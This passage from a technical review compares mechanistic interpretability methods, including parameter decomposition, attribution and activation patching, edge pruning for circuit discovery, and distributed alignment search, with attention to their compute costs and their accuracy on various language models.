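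The masks also seem to limit the alternative-pathway problem. VPD has no loss on hidden activations, yet its error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a run that trained on that error directly. VPD's subcomponents were far less consistent between random seeds than transcoders trained with a local loss. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its nearest counterpart in another run was about 0.5 for its reading and writing directions taken separately, and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix. The VPD paper suggests that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. This is possible, but it would make any single subcomponent weaker evidence of a distinct mechanism.

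Some subcomponents revealed structure that is hard to see in whole attention heads. In the second block, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately.

The researchers also manually changed the writing direction of one subcomponent involved in emoticons, which made the model more likely to complete emoticons with the letter "o". A trained low-rank adaptation made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy example.

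### How much attack a decomposition should survive

The adversarial evaluation used 128 texts and increasing numbers of search steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model gave the next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave it 44%, and a divergence of 25.3 would mean about 1 in 100 billion. Text generated under a 20-step attack still made some sense. After 160 steps, the masked model concentrates its probability on wrong tokens, since spreading it equally over all 50,277 possible tokens would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. All of this damage comes from parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant.

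Bushnaq and colleagues still think that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the inactive ones then add small errors that normally cancel. A perfect adversary could keep every error of one sign and remove the rest. A decomposition could withstand this adversary only by marking almost everything as important, even though the inactive circuits have very little to do with the output.

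The proposed standard is practical. If a researcher removes the subcomponents that matter for biology, the edited model should still work on other texts. The mask for that edit is very unlikely to match the random errors on any particular text. A flaw that affects many texts is more worrying because an ordinary edit could trigger it, so the evaluation uses the same masks for the whole batch.

That choice makes the result at 160 steps harder to dismiss. Errors specific to one text should not coincide across 128 texts, so at least part of the damage probably reflects systematic flaws. But the test may be stricter than necessary, because the search can remove one subcomponent of a mechanism without the other, which a researcher who treats them as a unit would never do. The authors don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suspect that much more is achievable with a better search.

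They also advise that deeper models may need more search steps, with a smaller learning rate to match, but they give no rule for how fast the number of steps should grow. Each extra step adds an estimated 11% to the compute used for the four-layer model. If the number of steps had to grow in proportion to depth, a 32-block model would need 16 instead of the two used for the four-layer model, and the total would rise from 11 to 39 full-pass equivalents. The compute per training step would then grow with the square of depth again.

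### Attempts on larger models

In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Other groups later tested VPD on single matrices in larger models and got poor results, including the low accuracy that Yan and colleagues found.

Cao and colleagues trained VPD on 2 billion tokens with three search steps per training step. In the odd-text test, where chance is 20%, VPD's components scored 37% on a matrix in the first block of GPT-2 small, but only 22% on a matrix halfway up Qwen-3-8B. Their own locally trained components scored 57% on the Qwen matrix. VPD's components on Gemma-2-2B scored at chance and were also highly redundant. The sets of tokens that activated two components overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for the local method. Ignoring low importances greatly improved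 the scores on the four-layer model but left them near chance on the two larger models.

The distance the training signal travels can't fully explain this. The GPT-2 matrix has 11 blocks above it and the Gemma matrix has 12, yet only the GPT-2 components scored above chance. Tuning may be part of the problem. Cao and colleagues used the same importance penalty weight for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues list it among the settings that usually need the most adjustment. But adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not change the conclusions.

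Even for one matrix halfway up Qwen-3-8B, a training step with the output losses needs an estimated 5 full-pass equivalents, compared with 0.5 for a local loss. Decomposing a whole model with 7 billion weights in its blocks would take roughly 11,000 H100-hours at half the maximum speed, about twice the estimate for the cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base. The 11,000-hour figure assumes the same number of tokens and search steps as for the four-layer model, and the same relative sizes for the dictionary and the importance network. The importance network alone would have about 130 billion weights.

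A well-funded laboratory could afford such a run, but the results on single matrices give little sign that the components would be worth the expense. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts, which would require fewer subcomponents and probably much less compute.

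## Learned masks for finding circuits

Circuit finding is limited from the start to a narrow set of texts. A circuit is the small part of a network that is enough for one behavior, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers describe it as a graph whose nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections through which later components read the outputs of earlier ones. They leave the weights unchanged and only choose which nodes or edges to keep. That choice depends on how removing nodes or edges changes the output, so it again requires intervened passes or a substitute for them.

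### One test per component

Activation patching compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. For the sentence above, the corrupted prompt could replace the second "John" with "Bob", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. The program runs the corrupted prompt and stores every component's activation. It then runs the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its corrupted value, and measures the change in the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the component has an effect of −2.

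Each component needs its own intervened pass. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so testing them all takes 156 passes per pair of prompts. Testing individual neurons takes far more passes because there are more of them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, when each neuron is counted separately at each of 1,024 tokens.

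The number of edges to test grows with the square of depth, because any component can read from any earlier one. A head also reads the residual stream three times, for the queries and keys that decide where it attends and for the values it copies. GPT-2 small therefore has 32,491 edges. Each test runs a part of the model that also grows with depth, so the total number of block evaluations grows with the cube of depth. With saved activations, the average test takes about a third of a full pass, and testing every edge takes an estimated 11,700 full-pass equivalents per pair of prompts.

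*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated these tests with a greedy search called ACDC, which patches one edge at a time and permanently removes it if the output barely changes. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about 18,000 seconds on an A100 to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient-based methods took less than 10 seconds.

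### Every effect from one gradient

Those faster methods build on attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a linear approximation to activation patching. Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation a, with everything else as in the clean pass. If a′ is the corrupted activation and g is the gradient of M at a, then

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) · g + terms of second and higher order.

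Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g.

The clean pass gives the activation a for every component, the corrupted pass gives the activation a′, and one backward pass gives the gradient g. Computing all the estimates takes 3 full-pass equivalents, regardless of the model's depth. The metric can't be the KL divergence, because its first-order estimate is always zero.

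Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Because the residual stream is a sum, patching the edge from component u to component v changes v's input by exactly a′ᵤ − aᵤ. The estimated effect is this difference multiplied by the gradient at v's input. The same three passes therefore cover all 32,491 edges, with one dot product for each.

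Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and s is the difference between their attention scores. The first token's share is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If moving all the attention from the second token to the first raises the logit difference by 4, then M = 4σ(s). When the corrupted prompt lowers s from 1 to 0.5, the slope at 1 is 0.79, so the estimate is 0.79 × (−0.5) = −0.39, close to the true effect of −0.43. But when it lowers s from 6 to 0, the head starts with 99.75% of its attention on the first token, and the slope there is only 0.01. The estimate is then −0.06, while the true effect is −1.99.

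This failure is called saturation. Another failure occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the linear approximation overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), citing Syed and colleagues, reports that the estimates explained only about 27% of the variance in the true effects on a task about Python docstrings. They still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average, because a circuit depends more on the ranking of the edges than on the exact effect sizes. But a single ranking error can be serious. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), one attribution circuit overlapped heavily with the circuit from exact patching yet performed much worse, probably because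 it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP.

### Repairs and the passes they add

Kramár and colleagues propose two repairs and call the result AtP*. One, for queries and keys, is to compute the new attention pattern exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example, the attention share falls by 0.4975, and multiplying this change by 4 gives the correct −1.99. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less than two forward passes.

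The second repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the later layer in the example raises the estimate from 0.02 to 2, so the component now shows up in the average. This takes L backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if they share their upper parts, so compute again grows quadratically with depth. At 32 blocks, AtP* takes up to an estimated 21.5 full-pass equivalents, compared with 3 for plain attribution patching.

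The repair to queries and keys takes less compute than GradDrop and seems to be more useful. It accounted for most of the improvement in the comparison shown for attention in Pythia-12B. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

Attribution patching can also serve as a filter. A researcher can test the highest-ranked components with exact patching. This catches components that the estimate overrated but misses those it underrated. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect they missed.

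Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the example where s falls from 6 to 0, using the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimate of −1.99. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested two versions with five steps each. One moves only the input embeddings between the two prompts and lets the network compute the rest, which takes an estimated 12 full-pass equivalents. The other moves each layer's activations separately, which takes about 167 full-pass equivalents at 32 blocks, even with saved activations.

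Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the expansion,

½ · (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They found that the error comes mostly from the layers after the patched component, so a correction based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. Their correction takes two backward passes per head, so the number of passes again grows with the number of heads. It can also be split into several smaller steps.

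| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

These are average errors for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. The correction works well on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and a single step can overshoot badly. In the saturated example, one step improves the estimate only from −0.06 to −0.24. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the models with 8 and 9 billion weights, while integrated gradients for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

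Zhang and Wang suggest saving compute by correcting only the components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. But finding those components already requires computing the second-order term, so this should mainly help the version with several steps.

*RelP* (2025) instead changes the rule for sending the signal back through the network. In tests on models as large as Qwen2-7B, it reports closer agreement with activation patching than attribution patching achieves, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

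### Testing all the parts together

Exact patching measures the effect of one component while the rest of the network is intact, and the gradient methods estimate the same effect. Both therefore miss heads that can replace each other. Masking one matrix at a time in parameter decomposition has the same problem.

Mask training avoids this by testing all the parts in one intervened pass. Each part has a mask value between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations. The loss is the KL divergence from the clean predictions plus a penalty on the number of parts kept. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every mask value, and repeated gradient descent steps determine which parts to keep. Once training has removed one of two interchangeable heads, removing the other would raise the KL divergence, so training keeps the second head.

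Each training step needs a clean pass, a corrupted pass, an intervened pass and a backward pass through frozen weights, which total 4 full-pass equivalents at any depth. The masks are the same for every text in the task, so training doesn't need an importance network like the one in parameter decomposition. But training takes thousands of steps, and the result applies only to that task.

### Edge Pruning step by step

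Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask value on every edge. Let yⱼ be the output of component j in the intervened pass, and ỹⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt. With mask value zⱼᵢ for the edge from j to i,

input to component i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where the sum runs over the input embeddings and all earlier components. If yⱼ is 10 and ỹⱼ is 4, a component with a mask value of 1 on this edge receives 10, one with 0 receives 4, and one with 0.25 receives 5.5.

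Edge Pruning needs a different sum of earlier outputs for each component. An ordinary residual stream can't provide this, because every component in a layer reads the same sum. Edge Pruning therefore has to store every earlier output separately and add them up again for each component. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, that means storing an estimated 1,641 vectors per token for each prompt.

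The sums also take computation. CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million edges, and each one requires multiplying a vector of 5,120 numbers by a mask value. This takes an estimated 20 billion multiplications per token, more than the 13 billion in an ordinary forward pass. The number of passes doesn't depend on the model's depth, but the work of mixing the outputs grows with the square of the depth. Masks on nodes avoid this, because every later component that reads a node's output receives the same masked version. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes masks of this kind for parts ranging from whole blocks to single neurons.

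To push the mask values towards 0 or 1, Edge Pruning adds random noise to a learned number for each edge and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. It then stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, 0.95 is stretched to 1.04 and then set to exactly 1.

Training on GPT-2 small lasts 3,000 steps. The target share of edges to remove rises steadily over the first 2,500 steps, and a penalty whose strength adjusts during training keeps the masks close to that target. Training had trouble removing enough edges with edge masks alone, so a second set of masks can switch off a component's whole output. At the end, the program rounds every mask value to 0 or 1, using a threshold that gives the desired number of edges.

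Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on completing sentences with the right name. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, and each method used 200 training examples. The compute estimate in the first row assumes one test of every edge.

| Method | Full-pass equivalents (estimate) | Time on one H100 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.3 million | 18,783 s | 0.92 |
| Attribution patching | 600 | 21 s | 3.47 |
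| Edge Pruning | 384,000 | 2,756 s | 0.25 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a usable circuit at this size. With 100,000 examples, it took 3,042 seconds, compared with 12,260 for attribution patching. This is weak evidence that Edge Pruning is faster, because attribution patching gained nothing from the extra examples and could have used only 200. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers that researchers had built from known programs. Its advantage was smaller on two simpler tasks.

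Different random seeds produce different circuits for the same task. Across 12 seeds, two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges, though their faithfulness hardly varied. As with the pruned circuits of weight-sparse models, a circuit that closely matches the full model's output doesn't necessarily work the same way. Somewhat reassuringly, Bhaskar and colleagues found that edges whose removal damaged the full model also mattered in the circuit.

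### A model with 13 billion weights

The largest model in the paper is CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", once with only an instruction and once with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Trained on instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
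| Trained on prompts with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit came close to the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt with less than 0.04% of the edges. The overlap between the circuits suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But a circuit with a thousand edges is still hard to understand, and Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of one.

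Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or 1,120 H100-hours, for 6,000 steps on prompts of at most 72 tokens. The multiplications would account for only an estimated 2 of those H100-hours at half the H100's maximum speed, even if every processor handled its own example on each step. Most of the time probably went to moving weights and stored outputs between processors. Better software could therefore greatly reduce the H100-hours needed for runs of this size, but they would still need as much memory.

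### Masks against attribution on the same benchmark

More recent comparisons are less favorable to masks. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits by faithfulness, defined as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model. Their main error measure is the area between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The mask method was uniform gradient sampling, which trains masks on all edges at once, like Edge Pruning, but samples the mask values differently.

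| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Trained masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |
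| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Mask training didn't fit on an 80 GB processor for the larger models, even with one example at a time. Mueller and colleagues left out exact patching, which tests edges one at a time, wherever it would have taken more than a week. Exact patching may have done poorly on Qwen partly because they could only run it on fewer examples, but the method itself also has limits. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than chance.

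The benchmark gives little weight to circuits with fewer than 3% of the edges, where masks have their clearest advantage. This may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Bhaskar and colleagues. Those sizes make up only 3% of the area, so failing completely at all of them would add just 0.03 to a method's error. Gao and colleagues found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution at every loss target in weight-sparse models, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also concludes that methods that optimize all the edges jointly tend to do better. Attribution with integrated gradients is the better choice for a rough map of a large model, while a mask is worth the extra compute when the researcher needs a circuit small enough to read.

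### Starting a mask from attribution scores

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined the two approaches by using attribution patching to discard the least important edges, then running Edge Pruning on the rest. On the name task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, the combined method took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. Its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 77.2% for Edge Pruning and 69.8% for attribution patching. It also kept a group of heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. Attribution patching gives these heads low scores because they work by influencing other heads.

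*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used scores from integrated gradients as the starting values for the masks, then trained them for 1,000 steps. On a measure that rewards circuits for favoring the right answer, the average rose from 1.59 to 1.75, and to 1.83 when the result was averaged with three sets of attribution scores. The match to the full model's behavior did not improve. The study tested only GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, although a good starting point would save the most compute on larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Llama-3.1-8B from another team's attribution-based method, but none from trained masks.

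## Learned alignments tested by swapping activations

A circuit shows which parts of a network a task needs, but not what information they carry. To test claims about that information, researchers write a causal model, which is a short algorithm with named intermediate variables, and look for the activations that hold each variable. An alignment is a proposed match between the variables and the activations.

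### The interchange intervention

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked a language model whether a price lies within a given range. One causal model for this task computes two true-or-false variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and outputs "yes" if both are true.

Suppose the base prompt has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The answer is "no" because the price is below the lower bound. The source prompt has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Its answer is also "no", but its price is above the lower bound. If the source's value for "above the lower bound" replaces the base's, both variables are true in the base run, and the causal model predicts "yes".

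The program tests this on the network by activation patching. It copies the activation that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run. If the network then answers "yes", that supports the alignment. The "yes" can't have been copied from the source run, because both prompts give "no" on their own.

Researchers call this kind of patching, where the answer is predicted in advance, an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy ("accuracy" below) is the share of prompt pairs that give the predicted answer.

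### Training the network or the alignment

In interchange intervention training, a method from 2022, the researcher decides in advance where the network will represent each variable, then trains the weights until swapping activations gives the predicted answers. This removes the search for an alignment, but the method builds a network with a known structure and can't be used to explain one that already exists.

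*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) kept the loss but froze the network and trained the alignment. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for a subspace (a set of directions in the activation) because a variable may be spread over many neurons.

One of their examples is a network that returns "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two neurons,

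h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first input should give "true", but swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". The neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the program rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

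DAS learns such a rotation from data. Let b and s be the base and source activations at one layer and token position, and let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap and the loss are

h = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb),

loss = −log p(y | base prompt, with h in place of b),

where y is the answer that the causal model predicts. The swap replaces the part of b that lies in the k directions and leaves the rest alone. Training changes only R.

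Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy for the two intermediate comparisons, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

### Two passes per example, many alignments

For a swap after block l in a model with L blocks, the source pass runs l blocks and the base pass runs all L. The backward pass then goes through the L − l frozen blocks above the swap. The total is

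l + L + (L − l) = 2L block evaluations,

or an estimated 2 full-pass equivalents wherever the swap is. A later swap shortens the backward pass and lengthens the source pass by the same amount.

Interchange intervention training takes more compute per example because it requires weight gradients and a backward pass through the lower blocks of both runs. When the swap is halfway up the model, each example takes an estimated 4.5 full-pass equivalents, but a single training run is enough.

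Researchers using DAS usually don't know the right layer, so they have to train a separate alignment for each one. In a 32-block model, training them independently takes an estimated 64 full-pass equivalents per example. If all the layers share the clean passes, the intervened forward passes and the backward passes each take L(L + 1)/2 block evaluations, and the total falls to 35 full-pass equivalents. Either way, the number of block evaluations grows with the square of depth.

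The right token position is usually unknown too, and testing ten candidates raises the two totals to 640 and 332. Searching over the number of directions k multiplies the totals further. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a brute-force search over independent training runs with different subspace sizes. Full scans are still in use. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports training an alignment at every layer and every position of its sentence templates.

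Careful code could greatly reduce the computation a scan needs. In models that read text from left to right, a swap can't affect earlier positions, so the program can reuse their saved attention keys and values. Suppose the ten candidates are the last ten positions of an 80-token prompt. The intervened passes then cover 5.5 positions on average, and the whole scan takes an estimated 25 full-pass equivalents instead of 332. Because the model is frozen, the clean activations never change, so the program can also store them and reuse them in every epoch. Wu and colleagues' published pseudocode does neither, and runs the whole text through every layer.

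### Two weeks on 16 processors

Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS removes the search over subspace sizes. It learns a full rotation of the activation and a boundary that determines how many rotated coordinates to swap. The boundary starts soft, so gradients can move it, and hardens during training. Choosing the layer and position still requires a scan.

Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, which has 7 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. They searched for alignments in seven layers (every fifth layer from 0 to 30) and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They also trained alignments on the token just before the price, where no alignment should exist. They trained each alignment with three random seeds.

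One training run took about 1.5 hours on an A100, and all the experiments took roughly two weeks on 16 A100s. That is about 5,400 A100-hours, enough for 3,600 runs. Covering all 32 layers would have taken an estimated 25,000 hours. Much of the run time was probably overhead, because the passes in one run would take only about 15 minutes at half the A100's maximum speed.

The causal model with two variables reached 86% accuracy at its best location, about the same as Alpaca's own 85% on the task. An alternative using the midpoint of the range reached only 70%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. The scan also showed how the information moves, which a method that returned only the best location would have missed. The two variables first appeared around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last token. Accuracy was much lower at the tokens in between.

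### Learning the token position

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to pick the positions. This network, an eight-block transformer, takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts. It selects which tokens' activations to swap and adjusts the subspace to fit the description.

HyperDAS was tested on Llama3-8B with the RAVEL benchmark. The score averages the share of activation swaps that change the intended fact about an entity, such as a city, and the share that leave its other facts unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7, while a version of DAS that always swaps activations at the last token of the entity's name scored 76.0.

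HyperDAS needed 2.4 times as much compute per epoch as the fixed-position version, so it saves compute if the researcher would otherwise try three or more positions. It also needs less memory when there are many facts to separate. For all 23 types of fact in RAVEL, it needed 68 GB, compared with 110 GB for the fixed-position version. But each HyperDAS model still works at one fixed layer, and Sun and colleagues scanned 16 layers to find the best one.

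It's less clear that HyperDAS finds where the model stores a fact. For names with three tokens, it mostly read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the base name. If a fact has one location, HyperDAS should read from and write to the same position. A version that enforced this scored only 76.9. Most of the drop came from the verb category, though, and the score on cities rose slightly. Sun and colleagues also had to hide part of the base prompt from HyperDAS, because otherwise it could detect whether the prompt asked about the targeted fact and swap only when a change would be correct, without finding the fact's location.

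### Finding the layer before training

The layer is easier to find with a rough test than with a trained alignment. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) studies how Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions, using a causal model with two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. A full DAS scan at the last token takes 520 training runs, one for each combination of 2 variables, 26 layers and 10 subspace sizes.

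PLOT first swaps the whole activation at each layer and records how the scores of the possible answers change. It then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, to compare these changes with the ones the causal model predicts. For each variable, it tests the six best-matched layers on further prompt pairs and keeps the best one. DAS then has to train only at the chosen layers, which reduces the number of runs to 20.

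| Method | Accuracy | Minutes on an A40 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.896 | 510 |
| DAS at the layers found by PLOT | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT alone, on principal components | 0.861 | 68 |
| Trained mask on principal components | 0.857 | 15 |

The last two methods use principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, instead of a learned rotation. The full scan did best, but most of its 510 minutes added only two percentage points.

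The rough test takes little compute because it needs no gradients and uses each pair only once. Swapping at all 26 layers for 200 pairs takes an estimated 3,100 full-pass equivalents, while one DAS run on the same pairs can take up to 40,000. The saving doesn't seem to depend on optimal transport. In a comparison without learned rotations, ranking the layers and their parts directly by swap accuracy scored 0.853, while two versions of PLOT scored 0.833 and 0.862.

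But a rough test can miss the right layer. Suppose one activation in the price example holds both variables. Swapping all of it makes the price "above the lower bound" but no longer "below the upper bound", so the answer stays "no" and the layer appears to fail. Swapping only the right subspace would have given "yes". The matching can also go wrong. When Chang and colleagues required every layer to match some variable, PLOT chose layer 6 for the answer's position in all five runs, and swaps there never gave the predicted letter. Allowing layers to stay unmatched fixed this.

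*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reduces the human work in DAS but hardly changes the number of passes, because training still has to run the model from the altered activation to the end. In ordinary DAS, the researcher has to write a complete algorithm and run it to label every pair. The new method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it reads the expected answers from the frozen model. It performed about as well as DAS with the same data and training budget.

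### Alignments that fit any network

Another way to use extra compute is to make the alignment more flexible. Arad and colleagues report that entrants in their shared task replaced the rotation in DAS with small nonlinear networks. This can raise accuracy, but the result may reveal little about the model.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an alignment that can use any invertible function can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. It shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

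Their experiments suggest that training often does find such an alignment. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, nonlinear alignments reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear alignments came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

This is a good reason to keep alignments linear, as Muratore and Mathis do. The restriction may exclude little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way, so exceptions are possible.

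Linear alignments can also exploit structure that arises by chance. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could partly control a random network if its hidden layer was much wider than its input. Wu and colleagues' alignment reached 69% accuracy on a randomly initialized 7-billion-parameter model, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and dropped to 0% when they changed the prompts. On the trained Alpaca, accuracy stayed at 83% with irrelevant sentences before the prompt, and an alignment trained on one price range reached 95% on another.

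Searching more locations inflates accuracy less than making the alignment more flexible. If 3,600 useless alignments each had a 50% chance of being right on each of 1,000 test pairs, the best would score only about 56%, but a flexible alignment can score 100% on a network that has learned nothing. Extra compute is better used on controls than on more powerful alignments. Testing an alignment on new prompts needs only forward passes, while repeating the search on a random network roughly doubles the compute.
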